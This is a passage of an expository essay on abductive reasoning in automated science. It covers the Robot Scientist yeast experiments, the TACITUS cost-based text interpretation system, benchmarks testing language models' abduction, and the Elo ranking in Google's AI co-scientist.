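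Suppose a strain lacks the gene ARO7, and nobody knows what ARO7 does. The permitted assumptions are that ARO7 codes for the enzyme of reaction 1, 2, 3 or 4. The integrity constraint is that a gene codes for only one of these enzymes. (This is a simplification, since some yeast genes code for an enzyme that catalyzes several reactions.) The strain fails to grow on a basic medium, and each of the four assumptions explains why. Without the constraint, any combination of one or more assumptions would explain it, giving 15 explanations.

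The next step is to add nutrients. The last row below shows the results for this strain from *Refining Metabolic Network Models in the Robot Scientist Project* (Craven 2009). The other rows follow from the simplified theory.

| Reaction that needs ARO7 | Nothing added | Chorismate | Prephenate | Phenylpyruvate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no growth | no growth | no growth | no growth |
| 2 | no growth | no growth | growth | no growth |
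| 3 | no growth | no growth | no growth | growth |
| 4 | no growth | no growth | no growth | no growth |
| Observed | no growth | no growth | growth | no growth |

Only the second hypothesis fits, and it is the right one. Phenylpyruvate doesn't rescue the strain because it supplies phenylalanine but not tyrosine.

*The Robot Scientist Project* (King, Young and colleagues, 2005) gives the example of inferring from a cell's failure to grow that it can't make tryptophan, when it might be short of tyrosine instead. Before anyone adds a nutrient, this inference has the same gap as the one about Peirce's beans.

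### Choosing the next experiment

Adding chorismate taught us nothing in this example, because all four hypotheses predicted the same result. A laboratory that always ran the cheapest experiment could waste a lot of time on tests like that. In 2001, Bryant, Muggleton and colleagues, in *Combining Inductive Logic Programming, Active Learning and Robotics*, described a program, ASE-Progol, that weighs the price of an experiment against what it would rule out. It aims to minimise the expected cost of eliminating every hypothesis but one:

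EC(H, S) = min [ C_t + p(t) × EC(H₊, S − t) + (1 − p(t)) × EC(H₋, S − t) ]

H is the set of hypotheses not yet ruled out, and S is the set of experiments still available. The minimum runs over the experiments t in S. C_t is the price of t, and p(t) is the probability that the yeast grows, which is the total probability of the hypotheses that predict growth. H₊ contains the hypotheses that remain if the yeast grows, and H₋ contains those that remain if it doesn't. Once a single hypothesis is left, the remaining cost is zero.

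Suppose three hypotheses remain for some other strain, namely that it can't make anthranilate, phenylpyruvate or hydroxyphenylpyruvate. Adding the missing substance would restore growth, and adding either of the others would not. Aberystwyth University's *Proof of Principle Experiments* gives their relative prices as 10, 30 and 195. If the probabilities (which are invented) are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, the expected costs are

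- anthranilate first: 10 + 0.9 × 30 = 37
- phenylpyruvate first: 30 + 0.2 × 10 = 32

Starting with phenylpyruvate therefore has the lower expected cost, although it is three times as expensive as anthranilate. If the three hypotheses were equally probable, starting with anthranilate would be better, with an expected cost of 30 against about 37. Hydroxyphenylpyruvate is too expensive to come first here, and nobody needs to buy it because the other two tests settle the question.

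This is Peirce's economy of research in a form that a computer can calculate, at least for small problems. Finding the best sequence of experiments is NP-hard in general, so ASE-Progol estimates the later costs. It multiplies the average price of the remaining experiments by

J = −Σ p(h) ⌊log₂ p(h)⌋

where the brackets mean "round down". J is roughly the number of yes-or-no results needed to identify the right hypothesis. For four equally probable hypotheses it is 2, as a good player of twenty questions would expect.

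The program also needs prior probabilities, which it derives from a measure called compression. Compression is higher when a hypothesis covers more of the observations with fewer conditions, and each extra unit doubles the prior. This is very close to Lipton's proposal that explanatory virtues should guide priors, though compression covers only simplicity and fit.

### The rediscovery task of 2004

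For the first trial, the team used the real version of the pathway in the example. Biologists already understood it well, so the researchers could hide the functions of some genes from the program and check its answers. According to Aberystwyth University, the robot had eight strains, each lacking a different gene, and nine nutrients to add singly or in pairs. That made 45 possible experiments for each strain and 360 in all. Running them all would have taken more than 180 days, but the robot was allowed five rounds, or ten days.

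In each round the program inferred which enzymes the missing gene might code for, picked an experiment, and sent instructions to a machine that mixed the yeast and nutrients. Technicians carried the plates to and from the incubators, but nobody helped design the experiments or interpret the results.

*Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist* (*Nature*, 2004) reported that, in the trial, choosing experiments by expected cost was 3 times cheaper than always running the cheapest experiment and 100 times cheaper than choosing at random. The threefold saving is what the reasoning about hypotheses added. Most of the hundredfold saving could be achieved by avoiding expensive nutrients, since the most expensive cost more than 900 times as much as the cheapest. In earlier computer simulations, Bryant and colleagues had found savings of five orders of magnitude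 over random choice for some levels of accuracy, so the laboratory saving was much smaller than the simulated one.

These costs cover only the chemicals. King and colleagues expected the hardware for the next robot to cost £450,000. Sparkes and colleagues conceded in 2010 that their robots were not yet cost-effective compared with human scientists.

The team also gave the task to nine graduate computer scientists and biologists. In a passage that Craven quotes, the team reports no significant difference between the robot and the best human performance in the number of rounds needed to reach a given accuracy. Matching the best of nine is a good result, but a comparison with so few people could easily have missed a real difference in either direction.

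However well Adam chose its experiments, the nutrients in stock could not narrow the answer down to a single enzyme for five of the eight genes. Its growth measurements were also noisy, mostly because it worked in a room that wasn't sterile and cultures contaminated one another. King and colleagues estimated the noise at about 25 per cent.

### Genes for orphan enzymes

Rediscovering what biologists had hidden was only a proof of principle. To find anything new, the team needed a model of all known yeast metabolism, with more than a thousand reactions instead of about ten. The purely logical method was too inefficient at that size. The *Supporting Online Material* for the 2009 paper describes its replacement.

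Adam tried to find the genes for yeast's orphan enzymes. These are enzymes that biologists believe yeast has, because the reactions they catalyze seem to take place, but whose genes are unknown. For each one, Adam's software first checked in its model that losing the reaction should affect growth. It then looked in a database for genes that code for the same kind of enzyme in other organisms, and searched the yeast genome for similar sequences. Each close match became a hypothesis that the matching yeast gene codes for the orphan enzyme.

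One of the enzymes, 2-aminoadipate transaminase, helps fungi make the amino acid lysine. Biologists had studied it since the 1950s, partly because a drug that blocked it might kill fungi without harming people. The database held only one gene for it, from the brown rat, and the search found three similar yeast genes: YER152C, BNA3 and ARO8.

The *Supporting Online Material* cites Peirce here and sets out the inference in evolutionary terms. The fact to be explained is the similarity between the sequences of a rat gene and a yeast gene. If both genes descended from one ancestral gene and kept its function, the similarity would be a matter of course. The abduction is reasonable but weak, because related genes often evolve different functions.

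To test a hypothesis, Adam compared a strain that lacked the gene with normal yeast. Adam grew each strain with and without a nutrient from a nearby part of the metabolism, with 24 copies of each of the four combinations on one plate. If the hypothesis was right, the nutrient should change the growth of the two strains by different amounts. The differences were usually small, because biologists had already found most of the genes whose loss has an obvious effect. Adam's software therefore tested statistically whether a difference could be due to chance. Adam took more than 6.6 million measurements in the whole study.

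The work of both robots fits Peirce's three stages well.

| Peirce's stage | The 2004 robot | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Abduction | infer which enzymes the missing gene could code for, given that the strain doesn't grow | find yeast genes that resemble known genes for the enzyme |
| Deduction | work out which nutrients would restore growth on each hypothesis | work out which nutrients should affect the strain differently from normal yeast |
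| Induction | grow the yeast and drop the hypotheses that fail | grow the yeast and test whether the difference could be chance |

Robot builders tend to use Peirce's terms differently. Gower, Korovin and colleagues (2024), in *The Use of AI-Robotic Systems for Scientific Discovery*, describe induction as the search for laws and abduction as the search for particular facts. In their example, which has the same form as Peirce's 1878 bean syllogism, someone who knows that yeast needs sugar sees a culture thriving in an unknown liquid and infers that the liquid contains sugar.

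### Twenty hypotheses and one probable mistake

Adam proposed and tested 20 hypotheses about the genes for 13 orphan enzymes. Twelve of them were new and passed their tests, meaning that chance alone would have produced such a clear difference in growth less than one time in twenty. Six others turned out to have good support in the scientific literature already, one was probably wrong, and for one the difference in growth could easily have been chance. (King later gave the number of known ones as seven.)

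If all 20 hypotheses had been false, about one should have passed by chance. Eighteen passed, so chance explains very little of the result. The six known genes are also useful evidence because they served as a blind test. Their functions had already been published, and Adam treated their enzymes as orphans only because its database was incomplete. For one of the six, the hypothesis was right, but Adam's own growth evidence was too weak to count.

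The team checked three hypotheses by hand, all about the lysine enzyme. They purified the proteins that the three genes code for, put each in a test tube with the reaction's starting materials, and found that all three carried out the reaction. They also bred strains that lacked two of the genes. Yeast lacking both ARO8 and BNA3 died. Losing both YER152C and ARO8 changed growth more than losing either alone, but losing both YER152C and BNA3 had little more effect than losing BNA3 alone. The *Supporting Online Material* concludes that ARO8 and BNA3 code for the enzyme and that YER152C "probably" does.

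These checks are much more direct than growth curves, but they covered only two of the twelve new findings, since ARO8's link to the enzyme was already in a database and so wasn't new. Two years after publication, King wrote in Scientific American's *Rise of the Robo Scientists* that nobody had reported a mistake, but that, as far as he knew, nobody outside his group had tried to reproduce the results. The lack of reported mistakes is therefore only weak evidence that the results are correct.

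Adam was probably wrong about the gene BCY1, even though the evidence for its hypothesis was some of the strongest in the study. Adam hypothesized that BCY1 codes for glutaminase, an enzyme that breaks down the amino acid glutamine. The model predicted that 11 nutrients would affect a strain without glutaminase differently from normal yeast, and all 11 did. But other biologists had good evidence that BCY1 codes for part of a system that regulates many enzymes, and losing that part might disturb growth in all these ways. The team allows that the gene could have both functions.

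Adam's model contained no control systems, so its software could not have proposed the rival explanation. Van Fraassen's bad lot is usually a worry about explanations that people haven't thought of. Adam's programmers had excluded this one before the first experiment, and running more of the same experiments would only have made the wrong answer look better.

### A fixed vocabulary

Each of Adam's hypotheses had the form "this gene codes for that class of enzyme". Yeast has about 6,000 genes, so anyone could list the roughly 78,000 statements of this form for 13 enzymes by pairing each gene with each enzyme. People chose this form and the rest of the framework. According to the University of Cambridge, the biologist Stephen Oliver and his colleague Pınar Pir helped build the model of metabolism and designed the basic format of the experiments, including the media and growth conditions.

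Critics have therefore said that Adam was a laboratory assistant, or that its discoveries were already implicit in the way people had set up the problem. Sparkes and colleagues reply that laboratory assistants do not generally form hypotheses or decide how to test them. King traces the second objection to Ada Lovelace, who wrote in the nineteenth century that Charles Babbage's planned computer could do only "whatever we know how to order it to perform". He answers with Alan Turing's argument that teachers don't get all the credit for what their pupils discover.

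The best reply is simply that nobody knew BNA3 codes for the lysine enzyme until someone tested it, even though the gene and the enzyme both had names. New combinations of old terms can be new knowledge, and much of ordinary biology consists of such combinations. Most of the work was narrowing 78,000 possible statements to 20 worth testing. King calls the resulting knowledge modest but not trivial, which seems fair.

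That reply answers the charge that Adam discovered nothing, but it doesn't show that Adam had new ideas in the sense Peirce meant when he said that only abduction supplies them. A biologist puzzled by BCY1 could have started to wonder about control systems, whereas Adam couldn't have proposed hypotheses about them until someone rewrote its model.

Gower and colleagues, including King, argue that the narrowness was partly a strength. The team left many facts out of the theory, which kept the reasoning manageable and limited Adam to hypotheses that its equipment could test.

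### From Eve to Genesis

The team's next robot, Eve, went into service in 2009 to look for drugs. Sparkes and colleagues describe a plan for Eve to start by screening compounds from a library of 14,400 until it has enough promising ones. Its software then looks for a pattern linking a compound's structure to its effect, and uses the pattern to choose what to test next. *Improving Reproducibility in Synthetic Biology* credits Eve with new drug candidates against *Plasmodium vivax*, a parasite that causes malaria. Eve's method is more induction than abduction in Gower and colleagues' terms, because it fits a general formula to data.

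Many later machines were built for a similar purpose. Michigan Engineering (2023) describes BacterAI, which runs experiments to find out which amino acids a bacterium needs. Each of the 20 amino acids can be present or absent, so there are 2²⁰ possible diets, or just over a million. The review *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories* (2025) describes a robot system that improved the conditions for an enzyme test after trying only 7 per cent of the possible combinations. A search like this can find the best conditions without explaining why they are best.

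King's group is building Genesis at Chalmers University in Sweden, and its aim is still explanation. Genesis will have 1,000 tiny computer-controlled vessels for growing yeast, while most biology laboratories have fewer than ten. The group wants to improve a model of the whole yeast cell, and to do so a thousand times more efficiently than human scientists could.

Its logical model, LGEM+, goes back to abduction of the 2004 kind, now with a general theorem prover. Suppose the model predicts that yeast will die without a certain gene, and real yeast survives. Something must be missing from the theory T, so the program looks for a hypothesis H that would let it derive the growth G. To find one, it turns the problem round:

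T and H entail G exactly when T and not-G entail not-H.

The prover therefore assumes that the yeast does *not* grow and derives which other statements would then have to be false. Each of those statements, if true, could explain the growth. The researchers discard explanations that no experiment could test and, among the plausible ones, prefer those that change the model least.

LGEM+ makes many errors that need explaining. When the group used it to predict which single genes yeast can't live without, it scored 0.266 on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect predictor. That was the best score for a method that predicts only growth or no growth, but it was well below the scores of the best numerical models. In the February 2026 revision of their chapter, Gower and colleagues still list connecting the model to the Genesis hardware as a next step. They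 also say that LGEM+ should include gene regulation, the kind of mechanism whose absence probably caused Adam's error about BCY1.

Gower and colleagues think future robot scientists could use language models, mainly to generate hypotheses. They think false claims do no harm at that stage, since experiments will test them, whereas a model that judges between theories might rely on data it has made up. They are right that testing a bad hypothesis doesn't require accepting it. But a yeast experiment takes days, and a language model can produce bad hypotheses much faster, so someone still has to choose which hypotheses to test.

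## Missing events in stories

Readers form hypotheses about events that a story leaves out. If a friend writes that she left her umbrella on the train and arrived at her interview soaked, you conclude that it rained, although she never mentions rain. Rain explains her otherwise puzzling message, so supplying the missing event is a small abduction. Researchers have been trying to get computers to do this since the 1980s, first with hand-written rules and later with language models. Short everyday stories are now among the most common materials for testing abduction in language models.

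### The cost of an assumption

In *Interpretation as Abduction* (1993), Hobbs, Stickel and colleagues proposed that interpreting a text means finding the minimal explanation of why it would be true. They worked at the research institute SRI International on TACITUS, a program that read reports of machinery breakdowns. A 1988 conference paper by Hobbs and colleagues, with the same title, analyses a typical report: "Disengaged compressor after lube-oil alarm."

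The reader has to work out which compressor and which alarm the writer means, what the alarm has to do with lube oil, and whether "after lube-oil alarm" describes the compressor or the disengaging. The word "after" also needs an event, but an alarm is an object, so the reader has to supply the missing event, which is that the alarm sounded.

TACITUS turns the sentence into a list of statements that would all have to be true. It tries to prove each one from its knowledge base, and it can assume any that it can't prove, at a cost that depends partly on grammar. Someone who writes "the compressor" expects the reader to know which one, so assuming an unknown compressor costs $10. "A compressor" is probably new to the reader, so assuming one costs $1. Nouns in these reports cost $5 because the reports usually leave out "a" and "the". Verbs cost $3 because they usually give new information. The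 highest cost, $20, is for assuming that two things are related without knowing how, because a reader who does that hasn't understood the phrase.

| Statement | Cost of assuming it | How a well-informed reader gets it |
|---|---|---|
| There is a compressor. | $5 | already knows of one |
| There is some lube oil. | $5 | already knows of it |
| There is an alarm. | $5 | already knows of one |
| The oil and the alarm are related. | $20 | the alarm is *for* the oil |
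| Someone disengaged the compressor. | $3 | assumes it |
| This happened in the past. | $3 | assumes it |
| One thing came after another. | $3 | assumes it |
| The later thing is an event. | $10 | a disengaging is an event |
| The later thing is related to something the sentence mentions. | $20 | it is the disengaging itself |
| The earlier thing is an event. | $10 | a sounding is an event |
| The earlier thing is related to the alarm. | $20 | sounding is what alarms do |

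Assuming everything would cost $104. A reader who knows the machinery and has the rules in the last column assumes only three statements, for $9, and those three are the news the writer wanted to report. Under this interpretation, "after" describes the disengaging rather than the compressor, because only the disengaging is already an event.

The rules carry weights. Suppose P₁ and P₂ together imply Q, with a weight of 0.6 on each, and assuming Q costs $10. Assuming P₁ and P₂ would cost $6 each (0.6 × $10), or $12 in total, so the program assumes Q. But if the text has already established P₁, the program needs to assume only P₂, for $6, and the more specific explanation costs less. The more specific explanation can also cost less when one assumption helps to explain two things. If P₁ and P₂ imply Q₁, and P₂ and P₃ imply Q₂, with the same weights and costs as before, then assuming all three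 Ps costs $18, while assuming both Qs costs $20.

These weights let TACITUS be cautious by default. Hobbs and colleagues point out that earlier diagnostic programs, including Pople's, always looked for the most specific explanation, since explaining chest pains as "chest pains" doesn't help a patient. A reader usually wants the least specific one. If a report mentions a fluid, it is safer to assume only that there is a fluid. But if the next sentence mentions a lube-oil filter, the reader should connect the two.

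The costs were the weak point of the method. Hobbs and colleagues set the weights by a "rough, intuitive sense" of how much each condition contributes, and planned to refine them on sample texts. In 1990, Norvig and Wilensky objected in *A Critical Evaluation of Commensurable Abduction Models for Semantic Interpretation* that the method used a single number for both how risky an assumption is and how well it explains. When a magician pulls a rabbit out of a hat, real magic would explain the trick perfectly, but it is a very risky assumption. Sleight of hand is easy to assume but explains less. It may be enough for the audience, but it leaves out how the trick was done, which a rival magician would want to know.

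They also showed that the program assigned similar costs to understanding a sentence and failing to understand it. In their reconstruction, interpreting "The box is in the pen" without working out what "pen" means costs $23. Working out that it is a fenced enclosure costs $20.80, less than 10 per cent cheaper. The program takes the cheapest interpretation however bad it is, and cannot report a failure to understand. Like Harman's rule, it can therefore choose the best of a bad lot.

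In another of Norvig and Wilensky's examples, a man is wondering about lunch when it starts to rain, and he runs into a restaurant. He is probably hungry and also wants to stay dry. As they understood the method, it would wrongly choose only one of these reasons because it prefers minimal explanations. Similarly, a preference for the fewest diseases can lead a diagnostic program to miss a patient's second illness.

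Eugene Charniak and Robert Goldman tried replacing the costs with probabilities in the late 1980s. But readers assume that events told one after the other are connected, so how often such events are connected in the world is a poor guide to what a writer means. In *Implementing Weighted Abduction in Markov Logic* (2011), Blythe, Hobbs and colleagues still described weighted abduction as arguably the most advanced approach. They conceded that it had "no clear probabilistic semantics", meaning that nobody could say exactly what probability a cost of $20 stood for. They rebuilt it in a logic whose weights do represent probabilities.

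### Choosing the missing event, and writing it

TACITUS could infer that an alarm had sounded only because someone had written rules about alarms. Language models learn such knowledge from their training text, so researchers could test them on almost any story. *Abductive Commonsense Reasoning* (2019), by Chandra Bhagavatula and colleagues, introduced ART, the dataset that most later work builds on. It contains about 20,000 short stories with more than 200,000 possible explanations.

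Each item gives two observations, one from before the missing event and one from after it. In a well-known item, a woman leaves a window slightly open when she goes to work, and comes home to find her house in a mess. In the choosing task, which is hypothesis selection, the model gets two candidate events and picks the more plausible one. The right answer here is that a thief got in through the window. In the writing task, which is hypothesis generation, the model gets only the two observations and has to write the event itself.

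In the original study, the best model chose correctly 68.9 per cent of the time and people 91.4 per cent, where guessing would get 50. Salimi and colleagues tested eleven models for their 2026 survey, and the two best, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, each got 87.2 per cent on 500 items. On the writing task, another language model rated 94 per cent of GPT-5.4's sentences valid and chose GPT-5.4's sentence over the human-written one 71 per cent of the time.

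Longer stories are harder. The table gives the best score by any of the eleven models on each choosing task.

| Test | What the model chooses | Best model | Average person |
|---|---|---|---|
| ART | the event between two observations | 87.2% | 91.4% |
| e-CARE | the more plausible of two causes | 88.0% | 92.0% |
| True Detective | the solution to a long mystery | 42.9% | 47.0% |
| MuSR, murder cases | the culprit | 68.0% | 92.1% |

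The average person is a low standard for True Detective, because the best human solvers score more than 80 per cent. MuSR is also the only test here on which the newer model did clearly worse. GPT-5.4 scored 60.8 per cent and GPT-4o scored 68.0. Salimi and colleagues told the models to reply with only the number of the answer, which is a severe restriction on a murder mystery, where the clues are scattered through the text and most people would want to make notes. OpenAI has also released stronger models since GPT-5.4, so these figures probably understate what current systems can do.

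### Diagnosis with and without a list

Salimi and colleagues found their clearest difference between selection and generation on DDXPlus, a medical dataset that gives each patient's findings and correct diagnosis. In one version of the test, the model ranks a list of candidate diagnoses. In the other, which Salimi and colleagues devised, it has to name the three most likely diseases without a list.

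| Model | Right answer in top three, list supplied | Right answer among three, no list |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 70.0% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 95.7% | 56.0% |
| GPT-4o | 96.7% | 59.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.7% | 63.0% |

All eleven models scored 36 to 48 percentage points lower without the list. This is consistent with INTERNIST-1's inability to diagnose diseases missing from its knowledge base. A bad lot would also lower benchmark scores in this way. When GPT-5.4 had to make its own list, it omitted the right diagnosis 37 per cent of the time.

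But part of the gap probably comes from the test's design. With a list of ten candidates, a program that ranked them at random would put the right one in its top three 30 per cent of the time. The list also shows the model the dataset's names for diagnoses. This matters because the scoring without a list was strict. The language model that did the scoring accepted synonyms and abbreviations but rejected any broader or narrower diagnosis. A model that answers "pneumonia" gets no credit if the answer key has "bacterial pneumonia", although many doctors would consider that a good start.

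Microsoft's MAI-DxO also has no list, and it diagnosed about four-fifths of much harder cases correctly in both the 2025 and the 2026 results. It could ask questions and order tests before answering, and its judge gave credit for answers that were close enough. Its results can't be compared directly with GPT-5.4's 63 per cent, because the patients and rules were different. But they suggest that 63 per cent, which GPT-5.4 scored in a single reply under strict marking, is not the limit of what language models can think of.

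The same gap doesn't appear in ART's everyday stories, where strong models wrote good missing events about as reliably as they chose them, though the two tasks use different kinds of score. Generation seems to be hard when there are many possible answers and only one counts as correct. In ART, almost any sensible explanation for a messy house is acceptable.

### Missing facts in small worlds

Some researchers avoid arguments about plausibility by using small artificial worlds with explicit rules. In ProofWriter, the model gets a set of facts and rules, and a statement that doesn't follow from them. It must list every fact that, added on its own, would make the statement follow.

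In a small example of the same kind, Anne is kind, anyone who is kind and young is happy, and anyone who is a student is young. Apart from the statement itself, there are two possible explanations for "Anne is happy", which are "Anne is young" and "Anne is a student". This task is close to abductive logic programming, the method behind the first robot scientist, but the model has to find the explanations without a logic program.

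GPT-5.4 had the best score, and it gave exactly the right set of facts in only 21.5 per cent of 400 problems. Its F1 was much higher, at 61.6 out of 100. F1 combines precision, the share of the model's answers that are right, with recall, the share of the right answers that it found:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A model that answers only "Anne is young" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/2, so its F1 is 2/3, or 67 out of 100. Under the exact-set rule, it scores 0. GPT-5.4 therefore often found some of the explanations but not all of them, or added some that don't work. On AbductionRules, a similar test that asks for one missing fact, GPT-5.4 scored 99.6 per cent. Language models seem to have little trouble finding one explanation in such worlds, but much more trouble finding all of them. Finding them all matters a good deal in science, because scientists can't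 rule out a rival explanation they haven't listed.

Salimi and colleagues also compared abduction with deduction and induction by pooling results from three earlier papers. The median accuracy was 79.96 per cent for deduction, 42.50 per cent for abduction and 28.8 per cent for induction. They rightly advise caution about these figures. Few of the experiments tested the same model in the same way on more than one kind of inference. The models are all old, from T5 and GPT-3.5 up to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The abduction results come from nine datasets with different tasks. Guessing gets 50 per cent when the task is to choose between two sentences, but almost nothing when it is to write a missing fact. The induction results come from only four datasets. A different mix of datasets could easily change the order, so the medians are poor evidence that abduction is harder for language models than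 deduction.

### Peirce's beans as a test

*Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models*, from Keio University in Japan, describes a more controlled comparison, using a test built from syllogisms like Peirce's about the bag of beans. In one item, the rule is that all things that were in the bag are white, and the observation is that these balls are white. The model chooses between three answers: the balls were in the bag, they were not in the bag, or neither is a good explanation.

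The researchers wrote 27 sets of terms and put each into eight patterns to make 216 problems. They then swapped the observation and the hypothesis to make 216 matching deduction problems. The results are for an earlier generation of models, from 2023 and 2024.

| Model and condition | Abduction | Abduction, when "neither" was right | Deduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no examples | 41.7% | 0% | 72.2% |
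| GPT-4, eight examples | 28.7% | 2.8% | 95.8% |
| Llama-3-70B, no examples | 37.0% | 0.9% | 53.2% |
| Llama-3-70B, eight examples | 75.5% | 63.0% | 84.7% |

Without examples, GPT-4 scored highest of the four models on the abduction problems, at 42 per cent, but it failed every problem where the right answer was "neither", which was half of the test. Answering "neither" every time would have scored 50 per cent. All four models also did worse when the rule contradicted common sense. People make the same mistake with syllogisms when they judge an argument by whether they believe what it says.

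A model that accepts an explanation even when none is good would be a worrying assistant. But the "neither" problems are odd, because in each of them one of the two rejected answers follows from the premises by deduction. For example, given the rule that everyone with a certain rash has measles, and the observation that these people have the rash, it follows that they have measles. In the Keio scheme the correct answer is "neither", because the rule doesn't imply that measles would produce the rash. A doctor would still be right to say that measles explains the rash, because doctors know more about measles than the rule contains.

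So a model could fail these problems by giving a true and useful answer. The results with examples partly support this reading. Llama-3-70B's score on the "neither" problems rose from 1 to 63 per cent after it saw eight solved problems, which suggests that it had failed partly because it didn't know the researchers' definition of a good explanation. GPT-4 got worse after seeing the same examples, so not knowing the definition can't explain all the failures. The researchers also limited answers to ten tokens (words or pieces of words), which left no room for reasoning.

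### Simple hypotheses

Even when several hypotheses fit, some are better than others, and simplicity is the most often mentioned virtue. Sun and Saparov (2025) state their finding in their paper's title, *Language Models Do Not Follow Occam's Razor*. Salimi and colleagues classify the paper's benchmark as a formal test. The model has to write the missing knowledge itself, and the scoring checks whether its hypotheses work and how good they are, without relying on a single reference answer.

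If you learn that Rex, Bella and Max are friendly dogs, you could explain their friendliness with three separate facts, one for each dog, or with the single rule that dogs are friendly. Both explanations entail the observations, so a test that checks only for entailment would score them equally. A test must also score simplicity to detect a model that tends to produce the separate facts instead of the rule.

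How much this matters depends on the subject. In an artificial world, the researcher can decide that the shortest explanation is the best. In medicine, two common diseases can together be more probable than one rare one, so a model that ignored Occam's razor there might be right. It would be more useful to know whether models prefer simple hypotheses where those are more often true, but a benchmark that always scores simpler hypotheses higher can't show that.

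### What the scores miss

Most of these tests treat one answer as correct, but a puzzling fact often has several good explanations. *Interactive Model with Structural Loss for Language-based Abductive Reasoning* (2021) gives an item from ART's training data with four hypotheses, two right and two wrong. It proposes that a model should learn to separate right from wrong without ranking the right ones. In *How well do SOTA legal reasoning models support abductive reasoning?*, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) object that the people who wrote and judged ART's explanations each relied on their own unstated assumptions. Whether a thief is a better explanation for a messy house than a bird, for example, depends on the neighbourhood and on how far the window was open. A model's answer may therefore differ from the answer key only because it fits different assumptions about the scene.

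Written explanations are even harder to mark. The easy way is to measure how closely the wording matches a reference answer. If the reference is "A thief broke in through the window", then "A bird broke in through the window" shares six of its seven words. "Burglars ransacked the place while she was out" shares only "the", although it is closer in meaning.

Newer measures compare meanings as well as words, but they can still be badly wrong. UNcommonsense contains unlikely outcomes for models to explain. In one item, someone dances terribly at a club and breaks a friend's toe, but the friends keep inviting them. The explanation is that the friends found the dancing hilarious. BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare an answer with the reference, gave the smallest model that Salimi and colleagues tested a slightly higher score than GPT-5.4, 89.0 to 88.4. But a judge preferred the small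 model's explanations to ones people had written only 16.5 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.4's 84 per cent of the time.

The judge in that comparison was itself a language model, Gemini 3 Flash. Salimi and colleagues sensibly instructed it not to reward length, polish or "AI-like style", but the instruction doesn't guarantee that these features had no effect on its judgments. Human judges would be a better check, at least on a sample. Formal tests such as ProofWriter need no judge, because a program can check whether the statement follows, but they achieve this by leaving out almost everything that makes explanation difficult.

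Salimi and colleagues also criticise the one-shot format, in which the model gets all the evidence at once and gives one answer. This format suits the modern sense of abduction better than Peirce's, because the model never has to decide what to test next. A model could name the wrong disease first and still suggest the blood test that reveals the right one. Salimi and colleagues would like future benchmarks to judge hypotheses by whether they lead to the right next step, such as the right experiment or the right place to look for a bug. Microsoft's diagnostic benchmark already does some of this by charging for tests.

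A model can also choose the right hypothesis for a poor reason. As Nguyen and colleagues note, a model that takes the ART test only has to find one hypothesis more plausible than the other. Burglaries are common in stories about open windows, so a model might pick the thief without using the fact that the house was tidy in the morning. It would score the same as a model that had connected both observations. Researchers could check for this by changing the story and keeping the same two hypotheses. If the house was already a mess when the woman left for work, the thief doesn't explain the mess, and a model that still chooses him was not choosing him for that reason.

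## Google's AI co-scientist

In February 2025 Google announced the AI co-scientist, a system of language models that proposes hypotheses for open research questions and ranks them before anyone tests them. Unlike the puzzle of the thief and the open window, these questions have no known answers. *Accelerating scientific breakthroughs with an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis and Natarajan, 2025) presented the system as a "virtual scientific collaborator". People still choose the question and do the laboratory work.

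### Proposing, reviewing and revising

A scientist starts by describing a research goal in ordinary language, along with any preferences and limits on the experiments. Several agents, each a language model with its own task, then get to work. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Towards an AI co-scientist*, divide the tasks like this:

- Generation searches the literature and simulates debates between scientists to produce hypotheses.
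- Reflection reviews each hypothesis, using web searches to check it.
- Proximity works out which hypotheses resemble one another.
- Ranking compares hypotheses in pairs, in a tournament.
- Evolution revises the leading ideas by simplifying them, extending them or borrowing from others.
- Meta-review writes an overview of the best proposals for the scientist.

The system also identifies patterns in the tournament's wins and losses and passes them to the other agents, so later hypotheses can avoid earlier faults. None of this retrains the language model. The scientist can use a chat window to add ideas, criticise the system's hypotheses or change its direction. The scientist also decides which proposals to test in experiments.

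### What an Elo rating measures

The tournament uses Elo ratings, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess players. If hypotheses A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected score of A is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

After the match, A's new rating is

R_A + K × (S_A − E_A)

where S_A is 1 if A won and 0 if it lost, and K sets how far one result can move a rating.

A new hypothesis starts at 1200. Suppose it is matched against a leading hypothesis rated 1400, and K is 32. The new hypothesis has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^0.5), or about 0.24. If it wins, it gains 32 × 0.76, or about 24 points, and moves to 1224, while the leader drops to 1376. If the leader wins, as expected, it gains only about 8 points and the new hypothesis loses the same number.

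A language model picks the winner of each match in the co-scientist's tournament, whereas the rules determine who wins a game of chess. The match includes a simulated debate if the hypotheses are near the top of the ranking. A high rating therefore means that the model tends to pick that hypothesis over the others it has been compared with. Suppose the model is biased towards detailed mechanisms and picks an elaborate false hypothesis over a plain true one 60 per cent of the time. In a long series of matches between the two, the false one will settle about 70 points ahead. Further matches would make that gap more certain but would not correct the error.

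The ratings are also relative, since adding 500 points to every hypothesis's rating would leave all the expected scores unchanged. A tournament among a bad lot still produces a winner, and the scientist could not tell from the winner's rating that the lot was bad.

Gottweis and colleagues checked the ratings against known answers using GPQA, a set of very difficult multiple-choice science questions. Answers with higher ratings were more often right, and the top-rated answer was right 78.4 per cent of the time. This is good evidence that the ratings contain some information about truth. But every GPQA question includes the right answer among its options, and a scientist with a new problem can't assume that the right answer is among the hypotheses being considered.

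Open proposals are harder to judge, even for people. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a test containing 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The task is to pick the proposal in each pair that experienced researchers preferred. Anthropic estimated that human researchers agree with the test's labels 77 per cent of the time, and language models agreed less often. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, warns that debates, reviewer agents and Elo tournaments all amount to "one model grading another".

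The same caution applies to one of Google's main results. On 15 research goals that experts had written, an automated evaluation rated the system's hypotheses higher as it spent more computing time on them, but this kind of evaluation is a weaker check than laboratory tests.

### Leukaemia cells and liver tissue

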